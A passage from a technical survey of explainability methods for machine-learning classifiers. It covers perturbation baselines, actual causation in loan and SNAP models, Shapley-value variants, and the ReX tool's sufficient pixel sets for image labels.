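With text, a tester can average the model's predictions over many words that would fit the gap. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared this with four other ways of removing random words. With averaging, the model's accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. They interpret low accuracy as a sign that the inputs are strange, but fluent substitutes can also lower it by supplying evidence for another label, as "short" did above. Averaging measures how much the model's answer depends on the writer's choice among words that fit. A word that is predictable from context will score close to zero even if the model relied on it, because most of the substitutes will be the same word.

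Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on masked inputs from the start, adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of what replaced the removed words made almost no difference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes such training a requirement, which perturbation methods fail because their baseline is off-distribution.

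Masked training is a good solution if the model trained this way is the one in use, but if it is a copy made for the test, the results are about the copy. Basu and Chakraborty raise this objection to F-Fidelity, a method that fine-tunes the model before testing it, because an auditor needs to know about the model as deployed. Masked training may also change the behavior being explained, since it rewards a model for using whatever evidence is left. Hase and colleagues found that the largest comprehensiveness scores found by random search fell by up to 24 points after such training. They suggest that words that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the edited inputs are off-distribution.

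Correcting the network's output takes less computation than retraining the network. Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear adjustment that makes predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions, and it often reduces missingness bias more than retraining does. The attribution then describes the network and the adjustment together. Fitting also pushes the prediction toward the original label when the mask covers the tumor, where a change to "healthy" would be reasonable.

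*Soft perturbation* avoids removing whole words. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, represent each word as a list of numbers and set a random share of them to zero, in proportion to the word's attribution score. To test comprehensiveness, they remove more from high-scoring words, and to test sufficiency, they keep more of them. They then counted how often each metric preferred a real attribution to a random one:

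| Metric | Whole words removed | Soft perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |

Without ties, a coin toss would score 50%. Ties count against a metric here, which may explain part of the shortfall, but even the improved figures are poor. Soft perturbation measures how the answer responds when the tester degrades the whole input according to a profile of scores, so it doesn't show whether any single word mattered. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that the metrics can compare methods unfairly when the methods remove different amounts of information. Suppose two methods rank two words in the same order, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other with 0.2 and 0.1. In the sufficiency test, the first keeps about 85% of the numbers and the second about 15%.

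### Is a blanked image a legitimate input?

Someone could reject the whole complaint because a trained model returns an answer for every possible input, including a photograph with holes in it. Hase and colleagues state this reply well, although they later argue against such edits. If a tester replaces some features and the model's confidence falls, the replacement certainly caused the fall. Asking what would have happened if the model had trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

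The reply is correct about what the test measures, and for some purposes that is what matters. A hospital whose scanner sometimes loses part of an image needs to know how its classifier handles black squares. It is less clear whether the test also reveals how the model reached its *original* answer.

Hase and colleagues object that people expect an attribution to reflect what a model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model, to judge the sentiment of single words and then replaces each word with a mask token. Every attribution depends on the model's output for that token, which never appeared in the sentiment training, so the output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. These attributions are therefore *socially misaligned*, meaning that they communicate something other than what people think they do. A defender could answer that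 the tester only needs to label the results properly.

AttributionLab is a harder case for the defender. The extra channels are inactive on the original images, so they contribute nothing to the original answers. Yet switching them on changed how the removal metrics ranked the attribution methods. Sridhar and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this. A lender could build a model that uses race when it judges real applicants but ignores it on the odd inputs that attribution methods generate. Each test result would be accurate, but the attribution would not show that race affected the real decisions.

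In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward requires that an intervention override the usual causes of the variable it sets, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be independent of the outcome's other causes. A black square can meet these requirements if the variable is a set of pixel values, since the network receives only pixels. It does not meet them if the variable is whether the tumor is visible, because the square also adds dark areas and sharp edges, which can themselves affect the answer. The defender is right about pixels, but a doctor who wants to know whether the tumor led to the diagnosis is interested in the second variable.

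### Nearest worlds and normal worlds

Lewis's version of the but-for test uses the nearest possible world without the cause. If we count changed words, "slow but film" is very near the original review. But reviewers don't write like that, so a world where the reviewer picked another word may be nearer overall. The word closest in meaning is something like "lovely", which leaves the model's answer unchanged.

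Lewis addressed a similar difficulty in *Causation as Influence* (2000). He argued that to ask what would have happened without an event, we should imagine it completely removed from history, rather than replaced by a barely different event. This is hard to do with a word in a sentence, because removing the word leaves a gap, and whatever fills the gap is either an approximation of the old word or new evidence.

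Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. In the strict version, a witness counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. For the film review, this rules out the deletion, the blank, the mask token and the average word, leaving "short" and "lovely" as replacements for "moving". The modified Halpern-Pearl definition requires only one alternative value that changes the answer, so "moving" is a cause because replacing it with "short" changes the answer, even though replacing it with "lovely" does not.

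Without this kind of restriction, the definition would produce far too many causes in image models. A corner of an image would count as a cause if some bizarre pattern of pixels there could change the label. The cat on the lawn is harder to exclude because it makes an ordinary photograph. The ranking would have to place an empty lawn above a lawn with a cat. That is reasonable, since most patches of lawn have no cat on them, but it requires much more than checking that the image looks real.

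Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, came close to implementing such a ranking. They give each edited image an "inlier score" between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the training data, with the original image at 1 and a completely gray one at 0. They then multiply the model's probability by this score, so strange images count for less. But the product is low both when the model is unsure and when the image is strange, and these call for different conclusions. Qiu and colleagues doubt that image generators solve the problem, because a picture can look realistic and still not belong to the true distribution.

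Which inputs are normal also depends on the model's training. A sentence full of mask tokens is abnormal for most classifiers but normal for one trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues' repair changes which inputs are normal without requiring different edits.

### Two planted cues

Many researchers have tried to avoid these problems by planting a cue in the training data and checking whether an attribution finds it. This works only if the network uses the cue. Zhang and colleagues planted two cues, one in the center of each image and one at the edge. A trained network reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but their tests showed that it used only the edge cue. An attribution that correctly left out the center cue would lose points on a benchmark that listed both cues as the right answer.

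Setting the weights by hand removes this uncertainty, but it does not always settle what caused the answer. Suppose a designer builds a network that answers "yes" if it detects either of two cues, and an image contains both. Removing one cue does not change the answer, and the two Halpern-Pearl definitions disagree about whether each cue is a cause, as they do for a fact stated twice. An attribution that scores both cues zero agrees with the but-for test, but it misses both if the answer key lists each cue separately. Inspecting the network further would not help, because the designer already knows every weight. The designer could identify the cause from the weights if one cue preempted the other, as gender preempted credit in the bank's first program.

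AttributionLab is designed to avoid redundant cues. Adding or removing any pixel in a colored patch has an equal effect on the network's numerical scores, but it may not change the reported color. If an image has 300 red pixels and 200 blue ones, the reported color is still red after any one red pixel is removed. Every red pixel is therefore a cause of the red score, but no single pixel passes the but-for test for the answer "red".

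## Household data whose entries depend on each other

Entries on a loan application are harder to change one at a time than pixels in an image, because someone whose expenses fall will usually have more cash left over. If a tester lowers the expenses and leaves the cash flow unchanged, the altered application may describe a household that doesn't exist. If the tester also adjusts the cash flow to match, it is unclear which entry changed the model's answer.

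Strobel and colleagues include these dependencies in the structural model and then compute every actual cause of a network's decision. Changing one entry now also changes the entries that depend on it, unless the tester holds them fixed, so the actual causes are no longer just the flip sets.

### Two causes of a high-risk score

In the paper's example, a network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. It receives five yes-or-no entries: high income (I), high expenses (E), negative cash flow (N), unsecured exposure (U) and a guarantor (G). Three of them depend on the others:

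E = I

N = min(E, 1 − I)

U = min(N, 1 − G)

Real people don't follow such rules strictly, so each equation also has a hidden background factor that reverses its result when the factor is 1. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow and no guarantor, but no unsecured exposure. The background factors must therefore reverse the results of the second and third equations. The network's score is 0.66, and the bank treats any score of 0.5 or more as high risk.

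| Entry changed | Held at its actual value | What else changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses no longer high | Nothing | Nothing | Low risk (0.41) |
| Cash flow no longer negative | Nothing | Unsecured exposure appears | High risk |
| Cash flow no longer negative | No unsecured exposure | Nothing | Low risk |
| Income no longer high | Any other entries | Depends on what is held | High risk |
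| Guarantor added | Any other entries | Unsecured exposure appears, unless held | High risk |
| Unsecured exposure added | Any other entries | Nothing | High risk |

High expenses pass the but-for test. Negative cash flow fails it but is still an actual cause, with the absence of unsecured exposure as its witness. No larger set of entries is a cause, so these are the only two.

A witness is needed because the reversed third equation gives the applicant unsecured exposure as soon as the cash flow improves, which is strange behavior for a household. If the background factor could prevent unsecured exposure but not create it, negative cash flow would pass the but-for test too.

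### Following one branch of the search

A direct search would try every set of entries as a candidate cause and, for each candidate, every choice of what to hold fixed. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm tests many of these choices at once. It gives each undecided entry a range that covers both its actual value and the value from its equation. It then carries these ranges through the equations and the network, computing the lowest and highest possible value at each step, to get a range for the score.

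If the whole range is at or above 0.5, nothing in the group can make the applicant low risk, and the algorithm discards the group. If it is all below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. If the range includes scores on both sides of 0.5, the algorithm splits the group by deciding one more entry.

Take high income as the candidate. The algorithm sets I to 0 and leaves the other four entries undecided, which gives 16 choices of what to hold. The score could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.00, so the algorithm splits the group on cash flow and then on expenses:

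| Cash flow | Expenses | Entries the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | I = 0, E = 1, N = 1, U = 0, G = 0 |
| Held | From the equation | I = 0, E = 0, N = 1, U = 0, G = 0 |
| From the equation | Held | I = 0, E = 1, N = 0, U = 0 or 1, G = 0 |
| From the equation | From the equation | I = 0, E = 0, N = 1, U = 0, G = 0 |

Each row covers four of the 16 choices, and its lowest possible score is at least 0.5. The algorithm discards all four groups, so high income is not a cause by itself.

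The ranges can extend beyond the real scores. For the guarantor, the first range runs from 0.35 to 0.83, but after one split both remaining groups turn out to be high risk. Wide ranges slow the algorithm but don't cause errors, because it makes a decision only when the whole range is on one side of the threshold. It also tests small candidates before large ones and skips any candidate that contains a cause it has already found, so every cause it finds is minimal.

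### How far the search scales

With 28 entries there are about 2.3 × 10^13 combinations, since each entry can be changed, held fixed or left to follow its equation. On randomly generated causal models of that size, the algorithm finished every run, in a median of 34.5 seconds. With 30 entries a third of the runs exceeded the 180-second limit, and with 34 all of them did. Exhaustive search finished at 20 entries but not at 22. In a test with 10 entries, varying the size of the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units made little difference.

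Of 115 completed runs, 68.7% had at least two minimal causes, 13.0% had one and 18.3% had none. Almost 30% had 15 or more. The effect in these tests was a score within 0.3 of the original, so a run had no cause when no permitted change could move the score further than that. Many causes were also large, and a search limited to sets of eight entries would have missed about 40% of all causes. An explanation that names one cause will therefore often omit others that meet the definition equally well, and a complete list may be too long for an applicant to use.

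### Reviews of food-assistance cases

Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest US food-assistance program. Officials reinvestigate a small sample of cases each year to find errors in the original decisions. The researchers trained a network to predict which decisions a reviewer would find wrong, and flagged a household for review if the output exceeded 0.5. The network was right 62.8% of the time, little better than the 60.3% it would get by never predicting an error.

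The causal model came from the federal regulation on eligibility. It has 20 yes-or-no entries, and the network receives all of them. Ten record basic facts, such as whether the household includes an elderly member. The other ten are derived from these using AND, OR and NOT. For example, a household passes the gross-income test if its income is low enough or if it has an elderly or disabled member.

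The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. With the links between entries in place, the median profile had 23 minimal causes. When the researchers treated all 20 entries as independent, the median rose to 50, and one profile had 475. They then applied each change found without the links and recomputed the ten derived entries. The household was still flagged in 167 of 1,118 cases (14.9%), so the researchers call these causes spurious.

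The SNAP test can reject a set of entries as spurious even when the set meets the paper's definition of cause. Suppose changing the set changes the decision when the links are ignored. With the links restored, a tester can still give the network the same input by holding every other entry at its actual value. The set therefore still passes condition AC2, and it either is an actual cause or contains a smaller one. In the loan example, negative cash flow would be spurious by the SNAP test, because recomputing unsecured exposure returns the applicant to high risk, yet the paper's own algorithm reports it as a cause.

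The more common fault is that causes found without the links between entries include unnecessary entries. Only 14.8% of these causes exactly matched a cause found with the links, so each of the others must contain a smaller cause. Changing one basic fact can alter several derived entries, but a tester who ignores the links has to change each of those entries separately.

The stricter test does show whether a change could work for a real household. In the SNAP data, the links between entries mostly hold by definition. For example, any household with an elderly member also has "an elderly or disabled member". A tester who changes the first entry while holding the second fixed may give the network an impossible combination, which, like a blanked-out image, is an input it has never received. The definition of actual causation permits these combinations even when the links are known. It also allows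 a cause to be a derived entry such as "eligible", which a caseworker can change only by changing the facts behind it.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Lower expenses might improve a household's cash flow even though the model looks only at cash flow. Researchers who use Shapley values have argued since at least 2019 about whether the expenses are then a cause of the model's answer or only of the household's situation. They disagree because the calculation requires an average score for each subset of features, which means choosing how to fill in the features outside the subset.

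*Marginal* Shapley values fill in the missing features from the whole dataset, which breaks their correlations with the known features. *Conditional* Shapley values preserve those correlations by using only cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features, adapted here to loans. A model returns 1 for negative cash flow and 0 otherwise, ignoring expenses. In the data, half of all households have both high expenses and negative cash flow, and the other half have neither. A household that has both gets a score of 1, compared with an average of 1/2.

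If we know only that expenses are high, the marginal average is still 1/2. The conditional average is 1, because every household with high expenses also has negative cash flow. The conditional Shapley value of expenses is therefore

½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼

and the model's only real input gets the other quarter.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third option. They set the known features by intervention and let the consequences follow, so the result depends on the direction of the link. Applying their rules to the same household gives the last three rows of this table:

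| Shapley value | Cash flow (used) | Expenses (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if expenses affect cash flow | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The same, but always adding expenses first | 0 | 1/2 |
| Causal, if cash flow affects expenses or both have a common cause | 1/2 | 0 |

The fourth row belongs to a variant that gives root causes priority. All the credit goes to the feature that the model ignores.

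### The case for breaking the links

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the model needs explaining. They distinguish a household's real expenses from the number someone enters into the program. Changing the entry does not change the household, so the other entries should keep their usual distribution. On this view, the marginal average is the effect of an intervention on the program's inputs, and calculating it does not require knowing how expenses and cash flow are related in the world.

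They also report experiments in which marginal values had smaller errors than conditional ones. But the models were linear, and the researchers took the correct attribution to be each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. This is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the researchers had already assumed that marginal values are correct, which is what the two sides disagree about.

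This view largely prevails in practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software use the marginal version by default. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found that the clearest of the versions they rated was one that treats every missing feature as independent. Its clarity doesn't make it more faithful, and it creates even more impossible inputs.

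### The case for keeping them

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values miss root causes whose influence passes through other features. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. Causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

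Conditional values also account for the season, but they treat any correlation as influence. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their equation, average blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 is typical of a diabetic who has eaten nothing or a healthy person who has eaten 100 grams. With that reading, a large breakfast is evidence against diabetes, so its conditional Shapley value is negative, even though eating it does not make the patient less likely to have diabetes.

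Martin and Haufe's causal version gives breakfast no importance. That is right as a description of diabetes, but a good diagnostic model would use the breakfast entry to interpret the glucose reading, so an explanation of why that model returned a low probability needs to include breakfast.

### Separate variables for the household and the form

Much of the disagreement disappears if the structural model includes both the household's real expenses and the expenses entry on the form. Suppose expenses affect cash flow and the model uses only cash flow. Lower real expenses would have improved the real cash flow, then the cash-flow entry, and then the score, so the real expenses are a but-for cause of the answer. The expenses entry is not a cause, because the model ignores it. Heskes and colleagues deliberately use one variable for both, as do Strobel and colleagues, so the claim that "expenses"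 caused the answer could refer to either the real expenses or the entry.

Which claim matters depends on who is asking. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of Shapley value on loan data. They ranked each applicant's features, then set them to the average one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. They conclude that a refused applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model. However, the test changes each entry without affecting the others, so it favors the marginal method, which makes the same assumption. An applicant who really cut their expenses would change several entries at once.

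In a second test, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40, because the model had picked one gene from each correlated group and ignored the rest. A biologist would want to find the genes that affect the response, whether or not the model used them. Conditional values also gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it. The researchers suggest using this property to detect bias, since a lender may remove a sensitive entry but keep others that are correlated with it.

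Causal Shapley values still don't settle cases like Alice's refusal because, as Urbaniak and colleagues point out, they have no equivalent of a witness.

### Where the links come from

Preserving the causal links between entries requires someone to know what those links are. Heskes and colleagues call a complete causal model "hardly realistic" and instead ask for a rough causal order and a judgement about whether features at the same level influence each other or share a cause. Even this information cannot come from data alone. They construct four causal structures with identical data, and their method gives features different credit depending on which structure is correct.

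SNAP is an unusually easy case because its rules are in a published regulation, whereas no regulation specifies how a family's income affects its expenses. Even for SNAP, Strobel and colleagues left out deductions, state waivers and special households, and they warn that a more complete model could change the 14.9% figure.

A second applicant in the loan example shows that one equation can change which entries count as causes. This applicant has high expenses, no high income, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, and the bank again predicts high risk. With the links between entries in place, the lack of a high income is a cause by itself. Without them, no single entry is a cause, and income counts only in combination with expenses or with unsecured exposure.

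Income is a cause by itself only because the background factor reverses the first equation, so that a higher income would *lower* this applicant's expenses. The expenses could instead be high because of a fixed rent, which fits everything the bank knows about the applicant. If so, a higher income would not change the expenses, and the score would stay above the threshold whatever else the tester held fixed. Income and expenses would then be a cause only together, which is one of the answers from the analysis without links.

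## The smallest set of pixels that keeps an image's label

Actual causes are easier to compute for images than for loan applications, because covering one part of a photograph leaves the other pixels unchanged, while the entries on an application depend on one another. ReX, the best-developed attribution tool built on the theory of actual causation, explains image classifiers. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how ReX searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the image's label when a fixed masking value replaces all the others. ReX needs no access to the network's internals, because it only submits altered images and reads the labels.

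### Four parts of a cat photo

ReX begins by splitting the image at random into four rectangles. It then tries every combination of visible and masked rectangles and records whether the classifier still gives the original label. Suppose an invented classifier answers "cat" when it can see both ears or the tail. The first split of a photo puts the left ear in part A, the right ear in B, the tail in C and only grass in D. Leaving out the whole photo and the fully masked one, there are 14 combinations to test:

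| Visible parts | Combinations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C, alone or with others | 7 | Cat |
| A and B without C, with or without D | 2 | Cat |
| Anything else | 5 | Not cat |

ReX then gives each part a responsibility score. It finds the smallest combination that includes the part and keeps the label, but would lose the label if any part were removed. The score is 1 divided by the number of parts in that combination. C is enough by itself, so it scores 1. A and B are enough together but not alone, so each scores 1/2. D is in no such combination, so it scores 0.

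The degree of responsibility defined earlier for repeated facts would give a different result because it starts from the complete input. In the full photo, the label depends on the tail only after one ear is removed, so the tail would score 1/2, the same as each ear. Chockler and colleagues define their score as in the example, which in effect starts from a blank image, but their published pseudocode uses the older formula.

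By default, ReX next divides only the smallest combination of parts that kept the label, which here is C. It splits C into four smaller rectangles, keeps everything outside C masked and scores the new parts in the same way. If the label had required two parts together, ReX would have kept one visible while splitting the other, then swapped their roles. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same score.

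An unlucky split, such as one that cuts the tail in half, can distort the scores. ReX therefore repeats the process from 20 random splits, divides each rectangle's score equally among its pixels and combines the results. Finally, starting from a fully masked image, it restores pixels in order of score until the classifier outputs "cat" again.

The resulting set certainly keeps the label, but it may include pixels that the label doesn't need. Chockler and colleagues prove that checking a set for unnecessary pixels is, in general, as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true. ReX's approximation takes about 6 seconds per image.

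### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* distinguishes three kinds of pixel set. Each set must be minimal, meaning that removing any pixel disqualifies it, though another set of the same kind may have fewer pixels.

| Kind of set | Test | In the cat photo |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Showing only this set keeps the label | The tail; both ears |
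| Necessary | Masking only this set changes the label | The tail and left ear; the tail and right ear |
| Complete | Both of the above | The tail and left ear; the tail and right ear |

A necessary set is a flip set in which masking is the only permitted change. Since the pixels don't influence one another, these flip sets are also the actual causes of the label under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The label "cat" therefore has two causes, each consisting of the tail and one ear. ReX would probably return the tail, which is part of both causes but not a cause by itself.

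Chockler and colleagues show that a sufficient set corresponds to the cause of a different event. A classifier given a fully masked image doesn't answer "cat", but it would if the tail were unmasked. The masking of the tail is therefore an actual cause of the blank image not getting the label. So ReX finds how little of the photo is enough to produce the label, whereas a flip set shows what the label depended on in the full photo.

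### Where sufficient sets and flip sets overlap

In the cat photo, every sufficient set shares a part with every flip set:

| | Flip set: tail and left ear | Flip set: tail and right ear |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient set: tail** | Tail | Tail |
| **Sufficient set: both ears** | Left ear | Right ear |

A sufficient set and a flip set always overlap if the classifier is *monotonic*, meaning that restoring more of the original image never takes away a label that a smaller part was enough to produce. If the two sets had no pixels in common, masking only the flip set would leave the sufficient set fully visible. The label would have to change, by the definition of a flip set, but a monotonic classifier would have to keep it, which is a contradiction.

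Conversely, for any classifier, masking a set that overlaps every sufficient set must change the label, because no sufficient set remains intact. For a monotonic classifier, the flip sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that overlap every sufficient set. Someone who knows all the sufficient sets can then work out all the flip sets, but knowing only that the tail is sufficient is enough to conclude that every flip set includes some of the tail, and not that masking an ear as well would change the label.

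Real classifiers are not monotonic. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* shows a ladybug photo in which a small set of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug". Restoring at most 20 more pixels changes the label to a young newt, but restoring the whole photo changes it back to "ladybug".

An example with three patches shows how the overlap can then fail. Suppose patch 1 alone gives "ladybug", patches 1 and 2 give "newt", and all three give "ladybug". Patch 1 is a sufficient set, and patch 3 is a flip set because masking it changes the label to "newt", yet the two sets share no patches. The overlap returns if we require a sufficient set to keep the label no matter which other patches are masked. Patch 1 does not meet that requirement.

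### Halpern's definition of explanation

Chockler and Halpern examine when a set of pixels meets Halpern's formal definition of an explanation, which is relative to the contexts that someone considers possible. For an image, these can be the original and all its partial maskings. Some features' values explain an outcome if they meet four conditions:

1. Setting the features to those values produces the outcome in every context considered.
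2. Whenever the values and the outcome occur together, at least one of the values is part of an actual cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller group of values meets the first two conditions.
4. The values and the outcome occur together in at least one of the contexts.

Chockler and Halpern prove that condition 2 follows from the others if the pixels are causally independent, every combination of pixel values is possible, the label depends only on the pixels, and some combination gives a different label.

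Condition 2 can fail if features depend on one another. Suppose A always copies B, and C occurs if either is 1. When both are 1, B passes the but-for test by itself, while changing A alone makes no difference to C. A is therefore not part of any actual cause of C, even though setting A to 1 guarantees C.

The definition allows several explanations of one outcome. If three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote, each vote by itself explains the win. In an image labeled "cat", either the ears and nose or the tail and hind paws might explain the label. Chockler and Halpern reject an earlier adaptation of the definition that would accept only the three votes together as an explanation.

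ReX's output qualifies only under further assumptions. ReX checks its final set against a single background, with every other pixel set to the same fixed masking value, whereas condition 1 covers every partial masking. The two tests agree for a monotonic classifier, but the ladybug pixels pass only ReX's test. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* treats the two definitions as equivalent without assuming monotonicity. ReX's set must also be minimal, which the approximation doesn't guarantee.

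### How large the sets are

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other attribution methods on three classifiers. Most of those methods only rank pixels, so the researchers restored pixels in each method's order until the label returned. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photo that had to be restored. Grad-CAM, unlike the others, uses a late layer of the network, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values.

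| Ranking method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three. The comparison favors it somewhat, because ReX searches for small sufficient sets and the other methods do not. On the vision transformer, LIME beat ReX on another common measure, the area under the curve as pixels are added back.

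Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 classifiers with 1,000 photos. The average set ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt model to 25% for an Inception model. Different classifiers also relied on different parts of the image. The average overlap between sets from the best models of each type was only 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical sets. Sets for wrong answers were larger than sets for right ones by only about 2.6% of the image.

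*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* found that, across ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while complete sets that also restored the original confidence averaged about 53%. ResNet50 generally had the smallest sets of both kinds. MobileNet had larger sufficient sets, and Swin-T had small sufficient sets but slightly larger complete sets than the other two models. The study does not report sizes for necessary sets separately, but every complete set contains one.

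Masking a complete set also shows how the classifier labels the remaining pixels. ResNet50 labeled one photo as a colobus monkey. With the complete set around the animal's muzzle masked, the label changed to guenon, another kind of monkey. The muzzle apparently helped the classifier distinguish between kinds of monkey, and the rest of the photo was enough to identify the animal as a monkey.

### Blank backgrounds and low confidence

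An image that is 97% blank is off-distribution, so its label may be misleading. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to virtually every image ReX creates, but say that the classifiers still give sensible labels and that ReX's pixel sets almost always overlap the outlines people draw around the objects.

This reply supports plausibility more than faithfulness. The overlap is also partial. In the tests by Chockler and colleagues, an average of 62% to 64% of ResNet50's sufficient set lay inside the outline on the two datasets that had outlines. Kelly and colleagues suggest that set size indicates how well a classifier handles blank backgrounds. If so, Inception's large sets may not mean that it uses more of an ordinary photo.

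A tester could fill the masked pixels with a more natural background. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* extends the definitions to allow pixels from another photo, but its experiments still set all the masked pixels to zero.

A second objection is that a sufficient set may restore the label with very little confidence. ResNet50 gave "washbasin" a probability of 0.60 for one whole photo but only 0.04 for a sufficient set of its pixels. The label still ranked first because the classifier spreads its probability over 1,000 labels. The small set shows which pixels put "washbasin" ahead of the other labels, but it explains little of the original confidence.

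The usual remedy is to require a minimum share of that confidence. For the washbasin, a complete set that met such a requirement reached 0.757, higher than the whole photo's 0.60. Matching 0.60 exactly took 82% of the image, because it required adding pixels that lowered the classifier's confidence. The tester has to choose the threshold, and Kelly and colleagues leave open how low the confidence can be before the set means nothing.

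### Several sufficient sets in one image

ReX normally returns one set, even if others would also be enough. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* introduces MultEX, which finds more sets by moving a small circular window over ReX's map of pixel scores. If the pixels in the window are enough for the label, MultEX removes the unnecessary ones and saves the set. If not, it enlarges the window or moves it toward higher scores. Finally, it selects saved sets that don't overlap.

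On ResNet50, MultEX found at least two separate sufficient sets in 3,590 of 3,923 ImageNet photos (92%). When each set had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, the number fell to 1,871 (48%), so many of the extra sets kept the label only at lower confidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) had earlier found about two separate sufficient sets of patches per image, or five if two sets could share one patch.

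The additional sets can expose errors. ResNet50 labeled a photo of a tennis player "racket", and two sufficient sets included parts of the racket. A third showed only part of the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident in the label for that set (0.25) than for the other two (about 0.23). Someone who saw only a set from the racket would have no reason to suspect a problem. Similarly, *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) adapted ReX to systems that locate objects and got a foot as the explanation for a person whose whole body was visible.

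Showing people several sets helps them predict a classifier's behavior. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a user study in which participants predicted labels for partly covered images. Their accuracy was 57% without a display of these sets and 86% with it, while ordinary heat maps made no significant difference. The display also showed what happened when one or two patches were missing from each set, which probably helped with this task.

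Having several sufficient sets also affects the deletion curve, on which a ranking does well if the classifier's confidence falls quickly as the top-ranked pixels are removed. ReX found four separate sufficient sets in a photo of a starfish, and the area under the deletion curve was 0.32 of the maximum, compared with 0.10 for a bison photo with only one important region. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a large area doesn't show that an explanation is bad. That is right for explanations meant to identify sufficient sets, but a ranking could still do well by putting a few crucial pixels from each set first. In the cat photo, deleting the tail and one ear is enough to change the label. The deletion curve measures how well a ranking finds flip sets, which ReX isn't designed to find.

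A complete list of sufficient sets may be too long to produce. If a classifier labels an image "green" when at least half its pixels are green, an all-green image with only 10 pixels has 252 sufficient sets of five pixels. Even a complete list would not show which set the classifier used, because ReX has access only to the labels.

### Explaining "no tumor"

Masking works poorly when the label indicates that something is absent. If a classifier outputs "no tumor" for a completely masked brain scan, the smallest set of pixels sufficient for that label is empty. Ranking pixels doesn't help much either, because a tumor could be almost anywhere in the brain, so every region matters about equally.

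Chockler and Halpern think Halpern's definition can still handle such cases if the tester chooses the contexts carefully. Tumors are so rare that, in a typical population, a single healthy-looking pixel could pass as an explanation of "no tumor". They recommend using scans from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumor and requiring the explanation to hold with very high probability, so that it has to cover the most likely tumor sites. If doctors know the minimum size of a tumor, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would also be enough.

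Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, instead look for a small edit to a scan the classifier labeled healthy that would make it report disease. They take a similar scan that the classifier labeled diseased, find its sufficient or complete set with ReX, and move pixels in the healthy-labeled scan toward that set's values. Complete sets worked better than sufficient ones, and on brain scans they changed 85% of the labels with fairly small edits. The edit doesn't have to look like a real tumor, or even like a problem to a doctor, because the researchers want to know what would change the classifier's answer.

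## Why this answer rather than that one

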